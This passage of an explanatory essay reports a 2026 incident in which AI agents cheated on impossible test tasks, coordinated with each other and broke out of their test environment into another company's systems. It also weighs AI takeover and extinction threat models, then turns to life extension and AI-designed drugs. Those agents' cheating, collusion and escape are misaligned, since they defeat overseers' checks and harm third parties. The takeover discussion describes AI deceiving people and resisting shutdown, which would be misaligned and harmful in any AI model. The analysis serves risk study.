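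A real incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by mistake, and OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent. Cheung, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, describes how agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One asked the others for help, and about 1,200 agents eventually used a shared message board. A group of them broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* calls it the first publicly known case in which autonomous AI agents designed and carried out such an attack.

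Gowers regards this and similar incidents as proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI can have the kind of wants people were worried about. What the agents did is hard to describe without mentioning aims. They sought access and help that nobody had offered them, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

But in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises using the thesis to explain the attack. Arepo argues that the thesis is too vaguely defined to have made meaningful predictions, and that on its best interpretation it predicts AI behaviour poorly. The attack has a more specific explanation. OpenAI trained agents not to give up and then gave many of them tasks they couldn't do. Someone who knew those two facts could have predicted trouble without a theory about almost all possible goals, and could also have predicted which agents were most likely to cause it.

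The agents' cooperation is also worrying, because a company that tests agents one at a time could miss what a large group can do. Cheung writes that within hours the agents could produce the answer to any task in the test. The incident also weakens the hope that the other 99 systems in the earlier example would restrain the one that misbehaved, although helping another agent cheat on a test is very different from joining a rebellion.

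The attack still fell far short of an attempt to gain power over humanity. The agents were trying to deal with a test, and nobody has reported that they planned to keep what they had gained, use it for a larger purpose or harm people who stood in the way. In Thorstad's terms, the attack is evidence for Goal Pursuit on a small scale, but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

It does weaken one of his reasons for confidence, the hope that models with a good understanding of morality would avoid exploiting badly specified goals. Today's models understand that cheating and breaking into other people's computers are wrong, and some have done both. Whether the same habit would become dangerous in a far more capable AI depends on whether its goals grew along with its abilities. An AI that ran a company for ten years would have more reason to gather money and allies than one that had to answer a test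 question by the end of the day.

### Would a misaligned AI bother to kill people?

An AI that took control of the world might still leave people alone. In the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would destroy them.

His main reason is that people and other living things contain energy and materials that an AI could use. An AI could get far more energy from the Sun, but an indifferent AI would also collect the energy in living things as long as they contained more than it took to collect. If it captured most of the Sun's light, the Earth would freeze and people would die anyway.

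Soares also expects the AI to see people as a threat, because they would already have built one superintelligence and might build another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them constantly.

Soares also doesn't expect trade to save people. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell dramatically, and many of those that remain are alive because people like them. A sufficiently advanced AI could take people apart and make something more useful from the same atoms. It would spare them only if it cared about them, and he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

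Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, replied that Soares had ignored how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. If the AI could use the resources of space for ten billion years, a month would be about one 120-billionth of that time.

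A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as protecting wildlife. Christiano therefore argues that even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh what an AI could gain by killing them, though a very weak preference for killing them would also be decisive. He thinks AI systems are likely to end up with messy and complicated preferences, so nobody can be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

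Preventing a rival superintelligence might also take few resources. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being. The guards would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, though he considered indifference the least likely of the causes he listed. He was most worried about a conflict between several powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but it could decide a war, so each side might seize whatever it needed from people. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Some AI systems might have goals incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

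Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but suspected that it would replace them with an improved imitation, much as people trying to protect nature might alter it to suit their tastes. He accepted that an AI might preserve people's minds and sell them to aliens, but said he hadn't thought much about such possibilities. His essay was about an AI that didn't care about people at all, and Christiano's main point was that this might not be the kind of AI to worry about.

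A further comment in the discussion gives a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took control would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. The chance of extinction after a takeover would then be about one in three. Combined with Carlsmith's original 5.4% probability that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, this would imply a 1.8% chance of extinction by that route. The commenter called the estimates extremely rough, and later added that both mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely.

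## Could an AI kill every human being?

An AI with a motive to kill everyone would still have to reach about eight billion people. They live on every continent, from crowded cities to remote islands, and many would hide or adapt once they knew they were in danger. As ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

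### How many people would be left

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He says a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

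No known epidemic has come close to that worldwide. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people there.

Where the survivors live also matters. If the 800,000 were scattered evenly, a city of a million would have 100 people left and most villages would have none, so survivors might struggle to find each other. If they were whole island communities, they would already have families, neighbours and a way of getting food. Survivors of a disease would probably be more like the island communities, because isolated places are the hardest to infect.

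*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament that counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which would require the deaths of 99.99994% of people. Forecasts by superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) imply that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction. Specialists' forecasts imply a 3.9% chance. These figures cover all engineered pandemics, few of which would involve an AI that went on looking for survivors to kill.

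### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

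They examined three threats that people often consider existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Nuclear war seemed the least likely of the three to kill everyone. An AI might help cause one if governments gave it a role in launch decisions, or if it deceived the people who make those decisions or took control of the weapons. But Vermeer expects some people to survive even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

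The death toll could still be enormous. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though other researchers expect less soot and a milder effect on the climate. The RAND finding depends on the size of today's arsenals. Countries had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a new arms race could produce more.

Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought that people or AI could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, because the AI would have to reach them some other way. The team couldn't tell whether this was likely to cause extinction, but wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if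 AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

For Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), journalists privately asked leaders of AI companies which risk troubled them most, and almost all named a deadly pathogen. The article calls this risk plausible but not likely.

The best evidence against the team's hypothesis came from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Vermeer doesn't expect ordinary global warming to kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. An amount smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole planet uninhabitable, so nobody would have to find the last isolated communities.

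The team described this as "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They also wrote that AI's role in it was unclear. Whoever made the gases would have to hide a huge industrial project from the rest of the world or be powerful enough to do it openly.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in these ways:

1. the objective of killing everyone
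2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of them would fail, and today's AI clearly lacks the last. It runs in data centres, which need electricity and repairs and would almost certainly stop working if most people died. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason to wait until robots could maintain its power stations and computers.

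Vermeer writes in Scientific American that each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out", but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI or from people.

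### Combining methods

One objection to the RAND study is that it considers each method separately. Vermeer and his colleagues acknowledge that a capable enemy might use several methods, so that one kills people who survive another.

How much this would help the enemy depends on who survives. Suppose each of three disasters would kill 99% of people if it happened alone. If survival were random each time, 80 million people would be left after the first, 800,000 after the second and 8,000 after the third. But if the same remote communities escaped every time, 80 million people could survive all three. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepts that one catastrophe could leave people less able to cope with the next, but considers extinction "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination".

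A surviving population might also fail to recover. The RAND team warn that even a population large enough to continue the species could be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If a population of 800,000 grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight billion again in about 925 years. If it shrank by 1% a year, the last person would die after about 1,350 years.

Early humans survived for a very long time without modern technology, which offers some reassurance. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate based on that record that natural threats have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any one year. At that upper limit, the chance over a 925-year recovery would be only about 0.1%. But early humans knew how to live in their surroundings, while survivors who had always bought their food might have to learn to farm in a damaged climate, possibly with a hostile AI still operating.

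### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, makes a more fundamental objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone while people could still resist, because it could take control first, as conquerors usually do, and decide later what to do with the population.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and that was enough to make the country surrender. An AI might need to kill even fewer if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to help. Once it had permanent control, it could kill people by any method over any length of time.

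The German occupation of the Netherlands shows that control can require far fewer deaths than extermination. But most Dutch people could expect to survive the occupation, and they might have fought on if they had expected the Germans to kill everyone. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and Allied armies freed the country by 1945. An AI would have to control the whole world to be safe from a similar reversal.

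If it managed that, the 800,000 survivors would be much less reassuring. An isolated community might survive a pandemic by refusing visitors for two years, but that would hardly protect it from an AI that controlled the world's factories and satellites and kept searching for a century.

### Can a threat be credible without a known method?

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already know about. Scientists in 1900 could not have included nuclear weapons in a list of ways to destroy a city. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, because these organisms might cause widespread lethal infections. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet may plausibly be the greatest direct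 risk of human extinction.

Nobody can test whether a method would work until someone describes it. One reader of the Observatory's article told the Observatory that it "could have done with a concrete example". Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so the first step should be to name a strategy it could use. The Observatory replied that people have committed genocide with simple technology once they controlled a population. This gives a concrete example of what could follow a takeover, but it doesn't explain how the AI would take over. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

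Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the same complaint using a standard formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

The hazard is the chance of a harmful event, the exposure is what people could lose, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall accepts that the exposure is enormous but objects that "AI" is far too vague to count as a hazard.

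Suppose an event would kill all eight billion people. If its chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If its chance is one in ten, the number is 800 million. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to investigate the hazard, but it isn't evidence of how likely the hazard is. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns multiply as forecasts extend further into the future, which makes them impractical to plan around.

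When asked how an AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky often compares the situation to chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a much stronger player without knowing which moves that player will make. If the beginner could predict the moves, the opponent wouldn't be much stronger.

The comparison works for chess because there are ways to win and strong players have a long record of finding them. It would fail for noughts and crosses, where a careful player can force a draw even against a superintelligence. So the argument needs a reason to think that a way of killing everyone exists and that people couldn't block it.

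If the figures in RAND's work on geoengineering are right, physics and chemistry allow at least one way of making the Earth uninhabitable. The figures don't show whether an AI could carry it out against opposition, or whether it would find an easier method.

Researchers can study some of the steps extinction would require without knowing the final method. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own evidence, including the step at which people fail to recover. Evaluators can test how well AI deceives people or avoids oversight, and engineers can judge how much of a power grid could run without human workers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to improve at long-term planning, concealing their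 actions and resisting shutdown, among other things.

Such tests could show that the danger was growing or that an important step was still out of reach, but they couldn't rule out an unknown method. Still, arguing that extinction is possible takes much less evidence than arguing, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that it is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

### Slower routes

If AI systems gradually took over the economy, people might die out without being attacked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could lead to extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. An economy could come to depend on many such limited systems.

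In Critch and Tsimerman's story about machines displacing farming, many people come to see robots as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon produce and buy most of the world's goods, and they outnumber human voters. Industries in which robots serve other robots come to dominate the stock market, so share prices have less and less to do with human prosperity. In some regions, machines release pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to change anything.

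Such an economy would avoid several of the obstacles RAND identified. Nobody would need to aim to kill people, and there would be no secret plan to discover, since each step could be legal and profitable. The machines would already be able to maintain themselves. If they used all the fertile land or poisoned the air everywhere, isolated communities would suffer too.

RAND's team wrote that extinction was not plausible in their scenarios unless someone intended it. That conclusion does not cover a possibility ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions, in which a highly capable AI alters the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival.

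But people who can't compete with machines for work don't necessarily starve. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size and humans owned 1% of it, they would have ten times their present income. If competition for land made food 100 times as expensive, however, that income would buy only a tenth as much food as people can buy today. The outcome would depend on who owned the land and whether governments protected farming. Critch and Tsimerman's story would also have to happen in every country, and even then some people would survive.

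Falling birth rates could end humanity without anyone being killed. Suppose women had 1.5 children each on average, when about 2.1 would keep the population stable. Each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last. By a rough calculation, the population would fall from eight billion to 5,000 in about 42 generations, or nearly 1,300 years. People would have plenty of time to change course, if they still had the power to.

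Critch and Tsimerman refer to work by Kulveit and colleagues on how people might lose that power. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. A co-author of that work writes in *Imagining the Digital Future's Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that disempowerment and extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually.

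### Loss of control without extinction

The difficulty of killing everyone is little comfort to people who mainly fear permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. RAND's study doesn't address this fear because the team deliberately examined only human extinction.

Benthall asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction. The usual answer is a permanent loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome, so a high answer doesn't show which of the two a researcher expected. Some people might consider a comfortable life under AI rule far better than death, while others might see it as a terrible loss even if nobody died early.

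Some critics question whether AI would take over at all. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to avoid giving important operations to systems they can't control. If they are right, people would avoid an AI takeover and any extinction that might follow it. An argument based only on the number and resilience of survivors gives no reason to expect that people would avoid a takeover. It is strongest for a sudden attack by an AI that has not yet taken control, and much weaker if an AI has already taken control and is still trying to kill people.

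## What stands between AI discoveries and much longer lives?

AI could help doctors cure several major diseases and still add only a few years to the average life, because people saved from one disease often die of another soon afterwards. A treatment that slowed or reversed ageing could add decades, but researchers would have to show that it worked in people, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

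### Why curing diseases adds so few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adults' risk of death rises by roughly the same percentage with each year of age. In rich countries today it doubles about every eight years. If *h*(*x*) is the mortality hazard at age *x*, then

*h*(*x*) = *h*(30) × 2^((*x* − 30)/8).

If the hazard is 0.1% at 30, for example, it reaches 0.2% at 38 and 3.2% at 70.

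Now suppose that medicine halves the hazard at every adult age. Halving cancels one doubling, so a 78-year-old has the risk that a 70-year-old used to have, and an 86-year-old has the risk of a 78-year-old. People reach each level of risk eight years later than before, and so they live about eight years longer. (The gain was six years in the earlier example because the treatment began at 60 and the hazard rose slightly faster.)

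| Change from age 30 onwards | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Half the hazard at every age | 83 |
| A quarter of the hazard at every age | 91 |
| An eighth of the hazard at every age | 99 |
| Ageing at half speed (hazard doubles every 16 years) | 106 |
| Ageing at quarter speed (hazard doubles every 32 years) | 153 |

To raise the average lifespan to 150 years without slowing ageing, medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every age to about 1/670 of its present level.

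The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the years gained by curing a single disease. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age, a complete cure lowers the hazard by 25%, which adds 8 × log₂(1/0.75) = 3.3 years. Published estimates are similar. *In Search of Methuselah* (1990), by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues, calculated from American deaths in 1985 that ending cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, and ending coronary heart disease three to four. Ending all circulatory disease, diabetes and cancer together would add about 15. These estimates assume that the people saved are as healthy as others their age. If they are frailer, the gain is smaller.

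Steele quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the end of disease is "within reach", perhaps within a decade or so. If that includes ending every condition that becomes common in old age, it would amount to a treatment for ageing, but curing only today's biggest killers would not.

### Are lifespans approaching a limit?

Olshansky and a new group of colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in Nature Aging in 2024. They looked for signs of faster progress in death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and in Hong Kong and the United States. They defined "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year. That is less than a third of escape velocity,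 but sustaining it would require death rates at every age to fall by about 2.6% every year.

Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years over the study period, or about 0.22 years annually, and the gains slowed. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, an article supporting the study, points out that these populations were the first to get new medical technology, so any acceleration should have appeared there. Deaths are increasingly concentrated between the ages of 65 and 95. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, the study concludes that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

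Peter Attia, a doctor who writes about longevity, takes this as further evidence that more people are nearing a limit on lifespan that hasn't moved. But gains in life expectancy would slow even without a fixed limit, because rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent. Saving an infant adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds about eight.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a paper from January 2026, gives several reasons for more optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions, including parts of northern Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease produced large gains after the 1960s, when many people thought progress was nearly over because doctors had brought infectious diseases under control. People have also repeatedly outlived the upper limits that researchers proposed,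 which is a good reason to distrust any exact ceiling. However, the paper's examples of a possible next "game changer" are advances against cancer and dementia, and even a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years.

A stronger reply is that nobody in the study was taking a drug that substantially slowed ageing, so past death rates can't show what such a drug would do. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, an interviewee compares the present maximum to a glass barrier and says that past data can't show whether anyone will break it. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that an industry that tries to treat the causes of ageing should achieve far more over several decades than one that treats only the symptoms. It accepts that nobody knows how well the first therapies will work.

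Olshansky's group makes the same exception, considering radical life extension implausible unless new technology addresses ageing itself, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Their results are strong evidence against the assumption in Amodei's forecast that ordinary medical progress would double lifespans in a century, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could find a treatment for ageing. Gefen explains that most current attempts are still in cell studies, animal experiments or preliminary human research.

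### From a target to a promising result

Drug developers usually begin by choosing a target, often a protein whose activity they want to change. They then look for a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in animals, then in people. AI sped up this process for rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, whose software helped choose the target and design the molecule.

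The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, mainly in older people. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. An AI system called PandaOmics analysed data from scarred tissue, scientific papers and patents, and ranked a protein called TNIK highly as a target. Another system, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block it. The company had a candidate ready for further development after about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the industry standard as three to five years, while Insilico Medicine (2026) gives it as 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico also says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

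Rentosertib reduced scarring in mice and rats, but results in animals can be misleading. Researchers usually produce lung scarring in mice with a chemical, whereas IPF in people has no known cause. Mouse studies of ageing can mislead too. Laboratory mice live for two or three years and often die of cancer, so a drug might lengthen their lives mainly by delaying tumours.

In a 2024 PLOS Biology review of several hundred treatments tested in animals, Ineichen and colleagues found that about half advanced to human studies, but only 5% won approval. Yet when researchers tested a treatment in both animals and people, the results agreed 86% of the time. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that poorly designed animal studies and early human trials partly explain why so few treatments won approval despite this agreement. If so, more careful experiments could help even without better animal models.

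Human trials normally have three phases. The figures below cover 2011 to 2020 and come from a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and two data companies.

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough to continue, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
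| Phase III | Does a larger trial confirm the benefit? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

A successful drug spends about ten and a half years in trials and review. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase I win approval, so a company needs 12 or 13 candidates for each success. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, and researchers often learn then that acting on the drug's target does little for the disease in people.

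AI may already be helping with phase I trials. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted early results for AI-discovered drugs and found that 80–90% had passed phase I. The figure for phase II was about 40%, but very few drugs had got that far. This pattern would make sense if AI were better at designing safe molecules than at identifying which targets matter.

### Rentosertib's results so far

Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and co-chief executive, told Drug Discovery and Development that phase I trials in healthy volunteers began in New Zealand in February 2022 and in China that May. The company completed both that year.

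The next trial, a small, early phase II study of 71 patients in China, mainly tested safety. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing plans for 12 weeks. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that 72–83% of patients in the treated groups had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% of those on placebo.

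The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as IPF gets worse. Among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest gain that matters to patients at about 80 ml.

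The difference between the two groups is 118.7 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts that difference between slightly below zero and about 250 ml, so it could be due to chance. The difference looked larger in the company's first announcement. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* gives the placebo group's decline as 62.3 ml, about three times the published figure.

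The safety results also matter for any future use against ageing. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing IPF drug. Someone with a fatal lung disease might accept that risk, but a healthy 50-year-old who would have to take the drug for decades probably wouldn't.

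Insilico Medicine announced a phase III trial in July 2026 and said in September that it had dosed the first patient. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure will be the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy.

Trial results can be hard to predict, as another IPF drug shows. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a phase III trial of admilparant with about 1,255 patients, nearly four times as many as Insilico plans to recruit. The 60 mg dose slowed the loss of lung capacity by a statistically significant amount, but the 120 mg dose did not.

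Insilico took about 30 months to get from the start of the project to human testing, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, which puts the start in about August 2019. If recruitment for phase III takes a year, the last patients will finish treatment in about September 2028, nine years after the project began. AI saved between one and three and a half years at the beginning, but even an AI that found the molecule instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

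### How long would it take to show that people live longer?

A one-year trial can show whether a drug protects the lungs. A trial of longer life has to count deaths, and the number it needs depends on how well the treatment works. For a trial with two equal groups, statisticians often use the approximation

deaths needed = 31 / (ln *R*)²,

where *R* is the treated group's hazard divided by the untreated group's. The number 31 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual standard of statistical significance.

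Suppose a drug immediately lowers the risk of death by 20% in people who would otherwise have a 2% risk each year. A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect this effect, which would take about three and a half years with 10,000 participants. If the drug halves the risk, the trial needs only 65 deaths, which would take about five months with the same number of people.

Slowing ageing is harder to prove because the benefit starts at zero and builds up. If a drug halves the speed of ageing, someone who takes it for five years ages by two and a half years. If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of ageing, their risk is then only about 20% lower than it would have been without the drug. A trial might therefore need many thousands of people and more than five years to detect the effect of a treatment that would eventually add decades to their lives.

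Rejuvenation would be much easier to detect. Suppose that a therapy gave 80-year-olds the bodies of 60-year-olds, and a trial treated 500 of them and left another 500 untreated. At the death rates in the first example, about 38 of the untreated people would die within a year, but only about seven of the treated ones. The trial could therefore show within a year that the therapy saved lives, without waiting for anyone to reach 150. But it couldn't show in that time how long the effect lasted, whether a second dose would work or whether the therapy caused cancer ten years later.

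Researchers can shorten trials of weaker treatments by counting diseases as well as deaths. The plan for TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, was to follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count new cases of several age-related diseases. Fewer cases among those taking metformin would show that the drug delayed illness, but researchers would still have to estimate how much life it added.

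### Can a blood test replace years of waiting?

A biological-age clock is a statistical model that estimates how old someone's body is, often from proteins in the blood. To build a protein clock, researchers measure thousands of proteins in many people and look for the combination that best predicts either their actual age or how soon they will die. If they then apply the formula to a 60-year-old whose protein pattern is typical of age 55, the clock gives a biological age of 55.

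Some aging clocks predict health well. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) describes clocks built from blood proteins measured in 43,616 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The clocks were also accurate in groups from China and the United States. People whose organs seemed old for their age were more likely to become ill or die, even after accounting for known clinical and genetic risks.

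A reliable clock would give researchers the quick measure of ageing that Amodei guesses they most need. But the changes it measures can predict death without causing it. Grey hair helps to predict age, and dyeing it doesn't make anyone younger. A drug might change proteins that accompany ageing without affecting the underlying damage. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that a clock may overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can yet tell in advance which.

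A drug can improve a blood test result and still do harm. People with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70%. But in a trial of some 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of those who were not, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Researchers had to count deaths to find the danger, because the drug looked excellent on the blood test alone.

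Insilico's researchers applied six aging clocks to blood from 42 of the 71 patients in the rentosertib trial. They measured nearly 3,000 proteins before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks. All six clocks indicated that treated patients had become biologically younger, while the placebo group changed little. After four weeks, the clocks trained on actual age showed a reduction in biological age of about 2.7 to 3.5 years. The Next Web attributes this reduction to the group taking 30 mg twice a day, but Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, attributes it to the group taking 60 mg once a day.

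Because the clocks agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But their agreement can't show that rentosertib affects ageing, because all the patients had a disease that changes proteins in the blood. If the drug made their lungs healthier, that alone might have made them look younger on the clocks.

The peer-review file for *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026) contains several more objections. Before treatment, the clocks' typical errors in estimating the patients' actual ages ranged from 5.4 to 16.2 years, larger than the improvement. These errors don't necessarily invalidate the result. A bathroom scale that reads ten kilograms too high can still show that someone has lost three, and a clock trained to predict death should give a high age to someone with a deadly disease. But comparing a patient's estimated ages over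 time works only if the error stays the same during treatment.

Another referee noted that many of the clocks moved back towards their starting values between weeks four and twelve. The analysis also included only patients who completed the trial without a severe adverse event that made them stop, so it left out some of the people who had tolerated the drug worst.

Zhavoronkov's team replied that improvements in lung capacity were only weakly correlated with falls in biological age. The patients taking 60 mg once a day had the largest lung improvement, but the clocks trained to predict death showed no benefit for them. This is some evidence that the clocks were measuring more than lung function. But they also missed an improvement that mattered to patients, which is a weakness in a test meant to replace clinical results. The team agreed to describe rentosertib as a candidate that needs further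 validation.

*An AI-Generated Drug Was Built for Lung Disease* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, found the agreement between the clocks convincing but wants to see the experiment done in healthy volunteers next. Such a trial would separate the drug's effect on ageing from its effect on lung disease, but it would not settle whether a younger-looking protein pattern leads to a longer life. The Next Web adds that no medicines regulator approves drugs on the basis of such clocks.

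### Zhavoronkov on doubling lifespans

Insilico's two chief executives have spoken very differently about the prospects for extending life. At a conference in Macau, Feng Ren said, "We might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*). In a September 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, Zhavoronkov called the idea that AI has brought us close to doubling lifespans "absolute nonsense" (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*).

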